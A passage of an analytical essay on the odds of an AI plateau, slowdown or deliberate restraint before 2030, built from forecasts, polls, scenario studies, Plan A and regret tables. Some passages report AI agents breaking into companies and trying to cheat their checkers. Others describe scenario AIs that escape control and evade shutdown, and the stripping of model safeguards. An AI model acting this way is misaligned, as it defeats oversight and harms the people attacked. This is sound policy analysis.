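Some leading researchers expect much faster progress than the LEAP panel does. On 25 November 2026, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg gave a provisional 65% chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028, according to *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (Digg, 2026). Legg has used the term for a system that can do the kinds of mental work people can typically do, a much lower bar than LEAP's. If 65% is right, there is at most a 35% chance that a plateau, a pause or anything else keeps AI below that level until 2028. Progress could still stop in 2028 with AI at about the level of an average person.

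Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, expects a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities within two to three years, as The Free Press Journal (2026) reports in *"It's Soon"*. If he is right, a plateau before 2029 is unlikely, but he attached no probability to his forecast. He also co-founded a company that sells AI.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, said in November that there was a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years, according to *"Sock puppets"* (Forbes Australia, 2026). A takeover requires that AI keeps improving, that nobody restrains it enough and that safety methods fail. If "high" meant 30%, for instance, his estimate would leave at most a 70% chance of a plateau or effective restraint in that period. His warning therefore sets only a loose upper limit on how likely restraint is.

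People who expect AI to affect society slowly do not necessarily expect its development to plateau. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, both of which transformed society, and argues that people can stay in control of AI without drastic policies. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly while people and organisations adapt slowly.

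### What traders were betting on

Questions on prediction markets are more precise and cover much shorter periods. On 10 October 2026, Polymarket traders gave a 40% chance that Anthropic would pause AI training by the end of that month, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026). The delay Anthropic announced in November fell outside that window. A market on one company over three weeks also gives no probability for an industry-wide pause or a treaty.

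The same day, traders gave a 6% chance that the "AI bubble" would burst by the end of the year, as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026) reports. This sounds reassuring, but the period was only 12 weeks. If the risk stayed constant, it would come to

1 − 0.94<sup>365/82</sup> ≈ 24%

a year, and to more than two-thirds by the end of 2030. The extrapolation is crude, because small probabilities in such markets are unreliable and much depends on what counts as bursting. It does show that a low price for this winter is compatible with a likely bust within a few years. Some LEAP panellists also see the building of data centres as a bubble, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Even so, a bust would more probably slow AI than stop it.

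### Public support and binding law

Americans are uneasy about the pace of AI. In an AP-NORC (2026) poll published in October as *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 64% of adults held that view and only 8% said AI was developing too slowly. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, 2026) reports a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Krueger cites polls in which Americans across the political spectrum favour a pause and most want American companies to stop even before Congress acts.

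Some voters acted on this feeling in the November elections. Krueger reports that 40 of 41 ballot measures on data centres went against the industry. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa unseated the long-serving governor, Greg Abbott, after campaigning mainly for an immediate moratorium on building data centres. In New Hampshire, the Republican governor, Kelly Ayotte, took up a similar call and won re-election. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants Democrats to put a pause on advanced AI at the top of their agenda from the first day of the new Congress.

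Krueger, who founded a campaign group on AI risk, reads these results as a vote against AI development itself. Some voters surely meant that, but others may have been thinking of electricity bills, noise or land. Blocking a data centre in one state also does not prevent a training run in another. Local bans could still slow AI if enough states adopted them, by making data centre capacity even scarcer.

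Even strong public support for a national pause would be weak evidence that a law was coming. People give up nothing by telling a pollster they support a pause, and pollsters seldom mention what it might do to jobs, share prices or the American lead over China. Supporters may also base their votes on other issues. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014), in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, examined 1,779 proposed policy changes between 1981 and 2002. When about 80% of the public wanted a change, the government made it within four years only about 43% of the time.

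A binding pause is probably less likely to become law than the average popular proposal. Some of the world's richest companies would lose money, and President Trump, who opposes slowing down, can veto bills until January 2029. Slowing AI worldwide would also require China's agreement. Companies are far more likely to restrain themselves voluntarily, and some already have, but their pauses so far have lasted only weeks.

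### What could turn alarm into a ban

A sudden shock might change these odds. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne) describes three routes to a ban: public reflection, persuasion by AI systems themselves, and accidents. Accidents could persuade doubters and give rivals an obvious point on which to agree. To have this effect, an accident must be large enough to alarm people, clearly caused by AI, and not easy to fix. AI clearly caused the July break-ins, but the problem was apparently easy to fix, since OpenAI resumed training once it had new safeguards.

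This leads Cappelen and colleagues to conclude that preventing one AI disaster could remove a warning that might have prevented a worse one. Suppose a safety system stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a stronger AI defeats the same system and destroys humanity. They therefore want safety advocates to prepare to use accidents to win a ban, though they do not support causing any.

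Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that accidents will prompt restraint in time, because companies can describe small ones as glitches and a large one may come too late. They think rapid job losses are a likelier trigger, because mass unemployment is harder to dismiss and could unite workers in many countries. In their replies to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne answer that labour unrest has usually only delayed automation. The Luddites, for example, failed to stop textile machinery in England. New Jersey's surviving ban on drivers pumping their own petrol is a rare success. Unrest also tends to stay within borders. A European ban would do little to stop research in the United States or China, and countries that carried on could expect faster growth. Job losses might therefore add to the pressure for national rules, but a worldwide ban would take more than that.

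### Four ways to survive

For Cappelen and colleagues, the technical and cultural plateaus are two of the four ways in which humanity could survive AI. If extremely powerful AI arrives anyway, it may have no goal that leads it to destroy humanity (alignment), or people may reliably detect and disable any that does (oversight). AI destroys humanity only if all four fail:

P(destruction) = P(*T*) × P(*C* | *T*) × P(*A* | *T*, *C*) × P(*O* | *T*, *C*, *A*).

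The letters stand for the *failure* of technical plateau, cultural plateau, alignment and oversight, and the bar means "given that". Four failures at 50% each give 0.5<sup>4</sup>, or about 6%. At 90% each they give 0.9<sup>4</sup>, or about 66%. Cappelen and colleagues work through several sets of beliefs:

| Outlook | Chance that technical plateau, cultural plateau, alignment and oversight succeed | Chance of destruction |
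|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90%, 90%, 90%, 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 6% |
| Believer in alignment | 10%, 20%, 50%, 40% | 22% |
| Believer in a cultural plateau | 5%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 48% |
| Pessimist | 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 66% |

They conclude that the risk is probably at least 5%. Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance still leaves a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI. To keep the total risk below 5%, that person must be more than 75% confident that alignment or oversight will work.

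The paper contains two slips, neither of which affects its argument. For a pessimist who gives each layer a 5–25% chance of success, it puts the risk at 24–81%, but the lower figure should be 0.75<sup>4</sup>, or 32%. It also says the strong optimist's chance of survival is 6,561 times the pessimist's, when it is only about three times as high. The 6,561 figure is the ratio of their chances of destruction.

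### Whether the chances can be multiplied

The formula is valid even if the layers depend on one another, provided that each probability is conditional on the earlier failures. People can go wrong by estimating each layer separately and then multiplying.

Suppose that half of all possible worlds are well governed and each layer fails there 10% of the time. In the other half, every layer fails 90% of the time. Each layer then fails 50% of the time overall, and naive multiplication gives 6%. The true chance that all four fail is

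½ × 0.9<sup>4</sup> + ½ × 0.1<sup>4</sup> ≈ 33%.

The risk is five times higher because one failure is a sign of being in the badly governed half. If the first layer fails, the second has an 82% chance of failing, and each later one about 90%.

A world too divided to ban dangerous AI would probably also rush its safety work, and Cappelen and colleagues accept that conflict between AI and people would undermine both alignment and oversight. But a ban may be more likely if technical progress doesn't plateau, because fast progress could frighten people into supporting one.

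Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that someone with no view either way should also end up with a higher figure than first appears, because of how the layers are related. Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, argues in the other direction that the list may leave out ways to survive, such as a world of many powerful AI systems in which friendly ones restrain hostile ones. The method would then give only an upper bound.

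Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept this in principle and are willing to add Dung's case as a fifth way, but they doubt that it changes much. They compare the problem to estimating how likely a friend is to come to a party. Once you have considered illness, a rival party and a cancelled babysitter, they argue, you have probably covered most reasons for staying away. The comparison is too reassuring, because people know from long experience why friends miss parties but have no experience of surviving superhuman AI.

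In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc challenges one of the inputs, the probability that conflict between AI and people would destroy humanity. Svarc argues that nation-states also seek power and come into conflict, but this alone does not show that they will destroy humanity, and the same goes for AI. One reply is that states deter one another because their power is comparable, while people may be unable to deter a much stronger AI. Svarc's point is still a good reason not to treat destruction as nearly certain if such a conflict occurs.

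Planners cannot use the paper's plateau probabilities, because they cover a few thousand years. A ban would have an even chance of lasting 2,000 years only if its annual risk of collapse were about 1 in 2,900. A five-year pause could be quite likely even if a cultural plateau in this sense is almost impossible.

### A probability tree to 2030

A probability tree for the years to the end of 2030 needs three inputs. The first is the chance that a technical plateau begins. The cost records of other technologies gave a 7% chance of no net progress over three years, which is a reasonable central estimate. The range around it is wide, at 3–15%, because those technologies are a poor match for AI.

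The next input is the chance of serious restraint if there is no plateau. Serious restraint means that, for at least a year, deliberate choices hold the frontier clearly below what developers could reach. The 43% success rate of very popular policies is too high an estimate for the reasons above, but a bad accident or a new president in 2029 could change the politics. This suggests a chance of about 20%, with a range of 5–40%.

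If neither happens, shortages or diminishing returns could still cause a slowdown, defined here as time horizons taking at least eight months to double, twice the recent four. Based on the cost records, the chance of progress falling below half its previous rate was about 23%. Spending almost certainly cannot keep growing at its present rate until 2030, though AI research may make up for some of the loss. A central estimate of 40% for a slowdown seems fair, with a range of 20–60%. All three inputs are judgements, which readers can replace with their own.

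The central values give these results:

- technical plateau: 7%
- serious restraint: 0.93 × 0.20 ≈ 19%
- slowdown without serious restraint: 0.93 × 0.80 × 0.40 ≈ 30%
- progress at about the recent pace or faster: 0.93 × 0.80 × 0.60 ≈ 45%

The next table moves one input at a time from the bottom of its range to the top.

| Input | Range | Chance of progress at the recent pace or faster | Chance that AI keeps improving without serious restraint |
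|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 3% to 15% | 47% to 41% | 78% to 68% |
| Serious restraint | 5% to 40% | 53% to 33% | 88% to 56% |
| Slowdown | 20% to 60% | 60% to 30% | 74% throughout |

How fast AI will improve depends most on the chance of a slowdown, while politics matters most to whether it will keep improving unrestrained. Critics of AI have discussed a technical plateau more than the other possibilities, but changing its probability moves either result by only 6 to 10 percentage points. Setting all three inputs to their extremes puts the chance of continued fast progress anywhere from 20% to 74%.

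Dependence between the inputs matters less here than in *AI Survival Stories*, because no branch requires four failures in a row. Suppose restraint has a 10% chance if shortages would have slowed AI anyway, and a 27% chance if progress would otherwise have stayed fast. The overall chance of restraint is still 19%, and the chance of continued fast progress falls only from 45% to 41%.

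## How scenario studies build the slow branches

Scenario writers try to describe what a slower world would be like, which a hospital or a finance ministry cannot learn from a forecast that gives a slowdown a 30% chance. They choose a few things that nobody can predict, combine different outcomes, and write an account of the most instructive combinations.

### How the British government built its scenarios

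The UK's first set, the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), came out of a rushed exercise for the AI safety summit of November 2023. Staff consulted more than 70 experts and chose five critical uncertainties, meaning factors that are highly important and very hard to predict. These were how capable AI becomes, who controls and can access it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how far countries cooperate.

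Each uncertainty became an axis with two plausible extremes for 2030. Taking one extreme from each axis gives 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 possible worlds. The team then used morphological analysis, checking every outcome against every other and removing the worlds that contradicted themselves. For example, AI that can do very little but runs most of the economy is hard to imagine. From the thirteen remaining worlds, experts voted for the five that seemed most diverse and informative. Because the vote favored variety, experts could pass over a likely future for an unlikely one that differed more from the rest.

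In June 2026 GO-Science rewrote the scenarios around six uncertainties. It separated job losses from adoption, since companies can use AI widely without cutting many jobs, and moved shortages of compute and data under capability. It scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty. Even the lowest capability score means AI substantially better than the models of mid-2026, so the slow scenarios describe a slowdown rather than a plateau.

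The score of 1 also represents much more capable AI than it used to. In "AI Disappoints", the slow scenario in the first set, AI has improved only somewhat since the early 2020s and investors are looking for the next big thing. In the slow scenarios of 2026, AI writes nearly all code.

### The same AI in two different societies

In those two scenarios, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, progress slows after 2028. By 2030 AI outperforms experts on tasks whose answers are easy to check, but it remains weak at open-ended work, at producing new insights and at retaining skills it learns on the job.

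| Axis | Slow Burn | Open Frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 |
| Distribution and access | 3 | 5 |
| Security | 4 | 2 |
| Adoption | 1 | 3 |
| Labour displacement | 1 | 3 |
| Global cooperation | 3 | 2 |

In Slow Burn, compute runs short, current designs approach their limits, and specialised jobs yield too little good data for training. A market correction in 2028 destroys many start-ups and slows British growth for a while but does not cause a recession. In Open Frontier, conflict in East Asia and export controls disrupt the chip supply. Businesses turn to open-weight models, which anyone can download and which need less compute. The falling value of the leading developers sets off a wider correction.

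Most of the other differences follow from who has the models and how closely they supervise them. In Open Frontier, companies can adapt a free model cheaply and let it act with little supervision. Productivity rises as a result, and many junior staff and some middle managers lose their jobs. Criminals can strip the safeguards from the same model. Attackers generally outpace defenders, and some AI systems escape control, gather resources and evade shutdown. In Slow Burn, legal liability, unreliable systems and public hostility keep AI under close supervision. Defenders mostly keep up, and a typical mishap is an agent deleting someone's emails.

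Slow Burn usefully shows that slower progress does not guarantee safety, but it now looks too mild. Its AI is more capable than mid-2026 systems, yet OpenAI's agents broke into outside companies only a month after GO-Science published the scenario. The claim that AI will still struggle to produce new insights in 2030 also looks wrong now, at least for mathematics, where AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October.

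Looking ahead to 2040, GO-Science warns that a slowdown could leave institutions unprepared for a sudden breakthrough if researchers find a new kind of model. It also thinks slower progress would help China overtake the United States, because competition would shift towards price, manufacturing and energy.

### Stalled and slowed progress in the OECD's study

In its February 2026 paper, the OECD sorted scenarios only by whether AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It described the AI of 2030 using nine indicators, which cover abilities from language and creativity to handling physical objects. Each indicator runs from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on all nine.

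If progress stalls, the scores stay the same. AI does short, clearly defined tasks, needs detailed instructions and still makes things up. If progress slows, the language score rises to 4, and the scores for social interaction, problem solving and critical thinking each rise from 2 to 3. AI becomes a useful assistant that can work through tasks that take hours or days, but it still learns new skills poorly after release, and robots mostly stay in controlled places such as warehouses.

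The paper also estimates the length of task that AI could complete with a 50% success rate in mid-2030. For a stall, the OECD doubled the 2025 figure. For a slowdown, it made each doubling take 30% longer than the one before, so the length of software tasks AI could complete would double in 7 months, then 9, then 12, and so on.

| Kind of task | Progress stalls | Progress slows |
|---|---|---|
| PhD-level science questions | 1 day | over a month |
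| Hard mathematics problems | 3 hours | 17 days |
| Software engineering | 4 hours | 2 days |
| Driving without human help | 3 hours | 10 hours |
| Using a computer | 3 minutes | 3 hours |
| Navigating websites | 4 minutes | 1 hour |
| Controlling a simulated robot arm | 3 minutes | 1 hour |

These days have 24 hours, so two days of software engineering is 48 hours of human work, more than a normal working week.

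The OECD concluded only that the evidence was too weak to rule out any of the four classes, including a plateau at about the level of 2025. But its paper says that some useful new algorithms were likely by 2030, and that scaling would probably bring small gains even if returns were disappointing. The nine experts interviewed for it all thought a wide range of outcomes plausible, but the abilities they expected matched slowed or continued progress.

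The paper's evidence ends in October 2025, and models had exceeded the stalled world before the paper was published. In December 2025, METR measured a horizon of about five hours on software tasks, already above the stalled world's limit of four hours for 2030. On the OECD's fastest path, where each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon would have been about 11 hours in November 2026. METR reported up to 27 hours that month, though on different tasks. Models also reached the slowed world's level of mathematics, that of a professional researcher, about four years early.

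A plateau that began in late 2025 is therefore no longer possible, but one could still begin later. The OECD notes that progress might stay fast until 2027 and then stop. One variant of its stalled scenario, "AI as a Narrow Tool", may remain plausible for longer than the main version. In this variant, AI keeps improving at coding and mathematics, but the gains do not carry over to other work. Many sceptics now expect something close to this.

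### A plateau with two endings

Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) at the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, also used expert consultation and morphological analysis in *Advanced AI*. They built five scenarios mainly from two variables: whether AI research speeds itself up, and whether one actor or many control the most advanced AI. Each scenario has two endings.

The web version, *The future of AI* from the Centre for Future Generations, tells the Plateau scenario almost month by month. Developers use up the good data on the internet, and synthetic data proves expensive and ineffective. They train agents with automatic checkers, but every field needs its own checker, and the agents learn to trick the checkers. A trade war and weak returns frighten investors. By late 2026 capabilities have levelled off, and in early 2027 a fictional company, FrontierAI, bets on one last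 training run with five times the compute used for any public model.

In the ending called "A bright winter", the run brings only modest gains. AI shares crash and many start-ups fold, but people keep using the models they have. Doctors learn to check AI diagnoses, small models run on phones, and by 2029 AI is an ordinary tool.

In "Decentralised mayhem", the run succeeds. Four months later, a rival releases the weights of a similar model with safeguards meant to resist tampering. A research collective removes the safeguards in December 2027, and automated hacking overwhelms shops, logistics networks and local governments. The United States, the EU and China then ban the open publication of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

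The mayhem comes from a false plateau, because officials relax just before the breakthrough. This is a valuable warning against treating a year or two of poor results as permanent. The timeline has proved less accurate, since capabilities and investment both rose steeply in the real 2026. The Centre for Future Generations was right that agents would learn to cheat their checkers, as OpenAI's agents apparently tried to do in July, but agents still became more capable.

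### Plan A, a slowdown by agreement

The AI Futures Project presents *AI 2040* as a recommendation, not a prediction. It describes how governments could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, assuming that the United States makes good decisions while every other country pursues its own interests. Vice President JD Vance read the group's previous scenario, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

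At its core is an arms control deal with China, as the blog Planned Obsolescence points out. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, and *A short summary of AI 2040* set out the main steps:

1. After several alarming incidents in the late 2020s, the United States proposes joint regulation. China accepts, partly because it is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie.
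2. Both countries declare their computing power, and the world stops new training runs while they negotiate.
3. Inspectors trace about 98.5% of existing chips, and the owners move them to licensed data centres that the other side can audit.
4. Training resumes under "Total Research Transparency". Companies publish their algorithms and give others access to their models, but keep the weights secret.
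5. America builds its new data centres in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada, each within easy reach of the rival's forces. If the deal collapses, both sides expect to lose them.
6. From the early 2030s the two countries raise a shared limit on capabilities. In the mid-2030s they stop at the level of the most brilliant humans and put these systems to work on alignment.
7. Around 2040, once they are confident that AI is aligned, governments give it control of the most dangerous decisions, such as launching nuclear weapons. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards.

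Plan A does not stop AI for good, because the AI Futures Project doubts that a treaty would last. The group also estimates that a secret project using the missing 1.5% of chips could reach superintelligence after somewhat more than a decade. It discusses a complete halt, called Plan S, that resembles the treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The group thinks even a well-run halt might collapse within about a decade, but it conceded in an online discussion that Plan S might be better than Plan A.

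Plan A would hardly feel like a slowdown. The economy roughly doubles every year, and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans have paid work, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Ordinary life changes far more than in Slow Burn. The plan restrains AI only in comparison with the uncontrolled acceleration forecast without it.

### Objections to Plan A

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* is broadly sympathetic to the deal but identifies a serious danger. The deal holds back software from about 2030 while the world keeps building data centres, so compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase in compute makes a runaway improvement in AI about five times faster. If the deal broke down, such a runaway would therefore be about 25 times (5<sup>2</sup>) as fast in 2033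 and 625 times (5<sup>4</sup>) as fast in 2040. A process that would have taken a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040.

The threat to destroy data centres is supposed to stop either side from breaking the deal. But inspectors would have to detect a violation within days or even hours, and the other side would have to carry out the threat, expecting to lose its own data centres in return. It would also have to destroy the cheater's chip factories and robots, which by then make up most of the physical economy, or the cheater could quickly rebuild. The cheater might also have already copied its best model elsewhere. Plan A needs each side to be willing to strike, which is much harder to arrange than the mutual reluctance to strike that makes nuclear deterrence work.

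Forethought suggests limiting hardware first and letting software improve slowly. If that went badly, governments could still build more data centres later, but they would be very reluctant to demolish existing ones. However, secret projects can steal better software more easily than they can steal a data centre, and AI that improves through new software may be harder to monitor than a larger version of a familiar model. These considerations matter less if disaster is almost certain without a deal, because a riskier collapse would then add little danger. If the risk without a deal were about 10%, a failed Plan A could make things much worse.

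Other critics doubt that the people involved would act as the scenario assumes. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* accepts that the threat of destruction makes deliberate cheating not worthwhile, but points out that the threat cannot stop officials from explaining away ambiguous warnings. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement asked why a frightened US government would leave such powerful technology with private companies instead of taking them over.

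Plan A also has little to offer if AI progress slows by itself, as both *A short summary of AI 2040* and readers of Astral Codex Ten pointed out. In that case, governments might have moved the world's chips to Mongolia and Canada to control a danger that was decades away.

### How the slow branches compare

| Scenario | What triggers it | What follows | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | shortages of compute and data, limits of current designs | little disruption, weak growth, public hostility | none, outside the study's scope |
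| Open Frontier | conflict that cuts the chip supply | cheap AI everywhere, layoffs, frequent cyberattacks | none, outside the study's scope |
| OECD, progress stalls | technical limits, lost investment, public caution or policy | AI stays near its 2025 level while use spreads | none, too uncertain |
| OECD, progress slows | the same causes in milder form | AI assistants that handle tasks of hours or days | none, too uncertain |
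| Plateau, "A bright winter" | data shortage, weak agents, loss of funding | a crash, then steady and widespread use | none |
| Plateau, "Decentralised mayhem" | the same, until one training run succeeds | open models spread and hacking surges | none |
| AI 2040: Plan A | a US–China agreement | very fast growth under a shared limit on capabilities | none, a recommendation |

Only AI 2040 gives restraint its own scenario. The OECD lists both policy and technical limits as possible causes of a stall, and gives the result the same scores either way. The cause matters, though, because a change of government could release an overhang if a law had held scientists back, but would change little if they had run out of ideas.

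GO-Science keeps British policy out of its scenarios. This rule makes sense for testing policies, although GO-Science admitted in the first set that a government doing nothing before 2030 was implausible. But the rule does not explain the lack of a deliberate slowdown, because Britain could not slow the frontier by itself and the rule allows the United States and China to act. Their governments do intervene in the scenarios, through export controls for example, but none of the five is about an agreement to hold AI back, which is the most obvious gap in the set after the events of 2026.

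The search for consistency creates another gap. GO-Science generally assumes that more capable AI will be more widely used, though it admits that law, culture or a shortage of compute could prevent this. If few organisations managed to use highly capable AI, it would look like a slowdown to most people, even if the frontier were still advancing quickly.

Fixed dates are a problem for all these studies. A scenario set in 2030 is easy for a ministry to plan around, but its starting point can be out of date by the time the study is published. GO-Science tries to avoid this by describing what AI can do compared with people instead of naming models. Dating events from the start of the slowdown would also help, because "two years after progress stops" will still make sense in 2028, unlike "a plateau in late 2026".

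### Whether scenarios should have probabilities

The OECD gave no odds because its experts disagreed widely, had little confidence in their own forecasts, and warned of factors that nobody had thought of. These practical reasons add to the general argument that nobody can calculate odds under deep uncertainty. Giving odds for Plan A would be even stranger, because they would depend on whether governments followed its recommendations.

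Assigning probabilities to detailed scenarios can also mislead. Six axes with five possible scores each give 5<sup>6</sup> = 15,625 combinations, so the chance that 2030 will match all six scores of Slow Burn is tiny. An official who saw a figure of 0.1% might ignore the scenario, even though many similar worlds would call for similar preparations.

The Centre for Future Generations names the scenarios of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) among the models for its own. Climate researchers have also argued about whether scenarios should come with probabilities. In 2001 the climate scientist Stephen Schneider criticised the IPCC for publishing emissions scenarios without them, because readers would then make up their own. Two of the scenarios' authors replied that future social choices, unlike repeated experiments, provide no frequencies from which to calculate probabilities.

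Schneider had the better argument, at least for broad questions such as whether AI progress will stall, because a study that calls every outcome plausible can hardly be wrong. Software time horizons exceeded the OECD's fastest path within months, but this does not count against the paper, which had ruled nothing out. The LEAP panel had given numbers, so its mistake was obvious when it underestimated time horizons.

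A sensible compromise is to give probabilities to broad classes of scenario but not to detailed stories. The OECD's four classes would suit this well because they cover nearly every possible speed of progress. The three trajectories into which GO-Science groups its scenarios would too. The appliedAI Institute's *AI Scenarios for Europe* already includes probability assessments, alongside three projections that look only 36 months ahead and differ only in the speed of progress. The probabilities can be wide ranges. Unlike the word "plausible", even an estimate of 3–15% for a technical plateau by 2030 is enough for a planner to see that a plateau deserves some preparation but should not be the main assumption.

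## What a plateau or a pause means for decisions now

Planners usually look for the best plan for the most likely future. Here that is continued rapid progress, which has slightly less than a 50% chance, so a plan that works only in that scenario will probably fail.

### Choosing without a reliable forecast

*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a study from the research institute RAND, calls this kind of problem deep uncertainty. It arises when people do not know, or cannot agree on, how the world works, how likely its possible futures are, or how to value the outcomes. All three conditions apply to AI. Researchers disagree about whether AI research can sustain itself, forecasters disagree about the odds, and philosophers disagree about how to weigh longer lives against the risk of extinction.

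Planners using RAND's method, robust decision making, look for a plan that does reasonably well across many futures, even if it is the best plan in none of them. They list their goals, the actions open to them and the things they cannot control. A computer works out how each plan would do under hundreds or even millions of combinations of those uncontrolled things. The planners look for the combinations in which their plan does worst, and change the plan. They include some far-fetched futures on purpose, because leaving out an important one does more harm than including an impossible one.

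*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how a Southern California water agency used the method to check its 25-year plan, which ignored climate change. In about 120 of 200 simulated futures, the plan cost at least 20% more than the agency's best estimate. RAND then tested a version that began with the same steps but had the agency compare projected supply and demand every five years and act if the gap was too large. This reduced the number of futures with such overruns to about 30. More water recycling and storage at the start reduced it to 25, so most of the improvement came from being ready to change course.

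The same RAND summary describes how two US government agencies concluded that federal terrorism insurance would cost taxpayers money, because they assumed that Congress would never compensate uninsured owners after an attack. Under almost any other assumption about Congress, the insurance saved money. AI planners could easily repeat this mistake by basing a plan on the guess that governments will never intervene.

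Walker (2014), in *Adapt or Perish*, sets out how to write a plan that can change. Suppose a health service wants to rely on AI for reading scans:

1. It defines success, such as fewer missed tumours, and its limits, such as the budget.
2. It chooses a basic plan and writes down what the plan needs in order to work, here a model that keeps improving.
3. It acts now against possible failures. A contract it can leave after two years is a *hedging* action, which limits the damage. Joining other hospitals to demand published test results is a *shaping* action, which tries to influence events.
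4. It picks signposts to watch and a trigger level for each, perhaps two yearly updates that find no more tumours than the last.
5. It prepares the response in advance, for instance by keeping enough training places open to hire more radiologists.

The fifth step is easy to skip. If the health service has closed its training places, noticing the problem in time will not help much.

### Four policies in four branches

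For example, a middle-sized country that cannot change the speed of frontier AI development by itself could choose among four options. It could pass strict binding rules now on the AI that companies may build and use. It could build the capacity to halt AI development by registering chips, training inspectors and passing emergency powers that it does not yet use. It could spend heavily on public data centres, or it could wait.

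These invented scores out of 100 show how well the country might do.

| Policy | Plateau | Slowdown | Restraint | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early binding rules | 30 | 55 | 55 | 70 |
| Capacity to halt | 50 | 65 | 65 | 55 |
| Heavy investment in computing | 20 | 70 | 25 | 80 |
| Waiting | 60 | 65 | 30 | 30 |

Computing hardware is a poor investment if AI plateaus, because it loses value quickly, and also if AI is restrained, because international limits might leave much of it switched off. Waiting does no harm if AI stalls, but it leaves the country unprepared if AI keeps advancing.

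A policy's regret in a branch is the best score any policy gets there minus that policy's score. In a plateau, waiting scores highest at 60 and binding rules score 30, so binding rules have a regret of 30. The last column weights each regret by the chance of its branch, using the earlier central estimates rounded to add up to 100%: 7% for a plateau, 30% for a slowdown, 19% for restraint and 44% for rapid progress.

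| Policy | Plateau | Slowdown | Restraint | Rapid progress | Maximum regret | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early binding rules | 30 | 15 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 12.9 |
| Capacity to halt | 10 | 5 | 0 | 25 | **25** | 13.2 |
| Heavy investment in computing | 40 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 | **10.4** |
| Waiting | 0 | 5 | 35 | 50 | 50 | 30.2 |

A government that wants to minimize its worst-case regret should build the capacity to halt AI development. If it instead weighs outcomes by their probability, investing in computing is the better choice, because the two scenarios in which that investment turns out badly have a combined probability of only 26%.

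Neither answer is very secure. In their 2003 book, Lempert and colleagues warn that minimising the maximum regret can give too much weight to unlikely disasters, and that people can manipulate the result by misstating how seriously they take each future. Here the result depends on including the plateau, which has a 7% chance. Without that column, binding rules would have the smallest maximum regret, at 15.

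The probabilities are no more certain. If restraint became more likely, and slowdown and rapid progress less likely, investment would stop being the best policy once the chance of restraint passed about 24%, which is well within the earlier estimates of 5% to 37%. Waiting is the only policy that looks poor under nearly all reasonable beliefs. It is the best choice only if a plateau is more than about 65% likely.

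The scores matter as much as the odds. Someone who thinks rapid progress will end in disaster whatever a middle-sized country does should give every policy the same score in the rapid-progress column. Every regret in that column is then zero, and the capacity to halt is the best choice by a wide margin.

A plan that can change does better than any of the four. Suppose the country builds the capacity to halt, reserves land and grid connections for data centres, and builds them only if progress stays fast. This plan might score 45, 65, 60 and 70, giving regrets of 15, 5, 5 and 10. That lowers the maximum regret to 15 and the expected regret to 7.9. Its weakness is delay, since a data centre takes a year or more to build. But it would still have the lowest expected regret if the delay lowered its score under rapid progress by up to 15 points instead of 10.

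The United States and China need a different calculation because their choices affect which branch occurs. If American rules made restraint more likely, the row for binding rules would need its own probabilities, and the US government should compare expected scores instead of regrets.

### What a plateau would leave behind

If AI stopped improving tomorrow, the models that broke into outside companies in July would still exist. GO-Science warns that AI could do serious harm even without dramatic improvements, through cyberattacks, misuse of its scientific abilities, systems outside human control, or people's dependence on it. Operators of American critical infrastructure are already adopting AI faster than they can guard against the risks, according to *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026). A plateau could speed up adoption, because a power company waiting for a better model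 would have no reason to keep waiting.

Control over the best models would also weaken. Downloadable models would catch up within about a year, as they would after an American halt, and people could run them without the developer's filters. Protecting the likely targets would then matter more than supervising a few companies. But tests and repairs designed for today's models would stay useful for years, an advantage defenders lack now.

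If AI progress plateaued, many large investments would fail, particularly those that depend on each generation of models earning much more than the last. Governments could also lose money if they had guaranteed loans or promised to buy computing power. They should still keep their AI inspectors after two years of little progress, because the apparent plateau might not last.

### Using a pause and ending it

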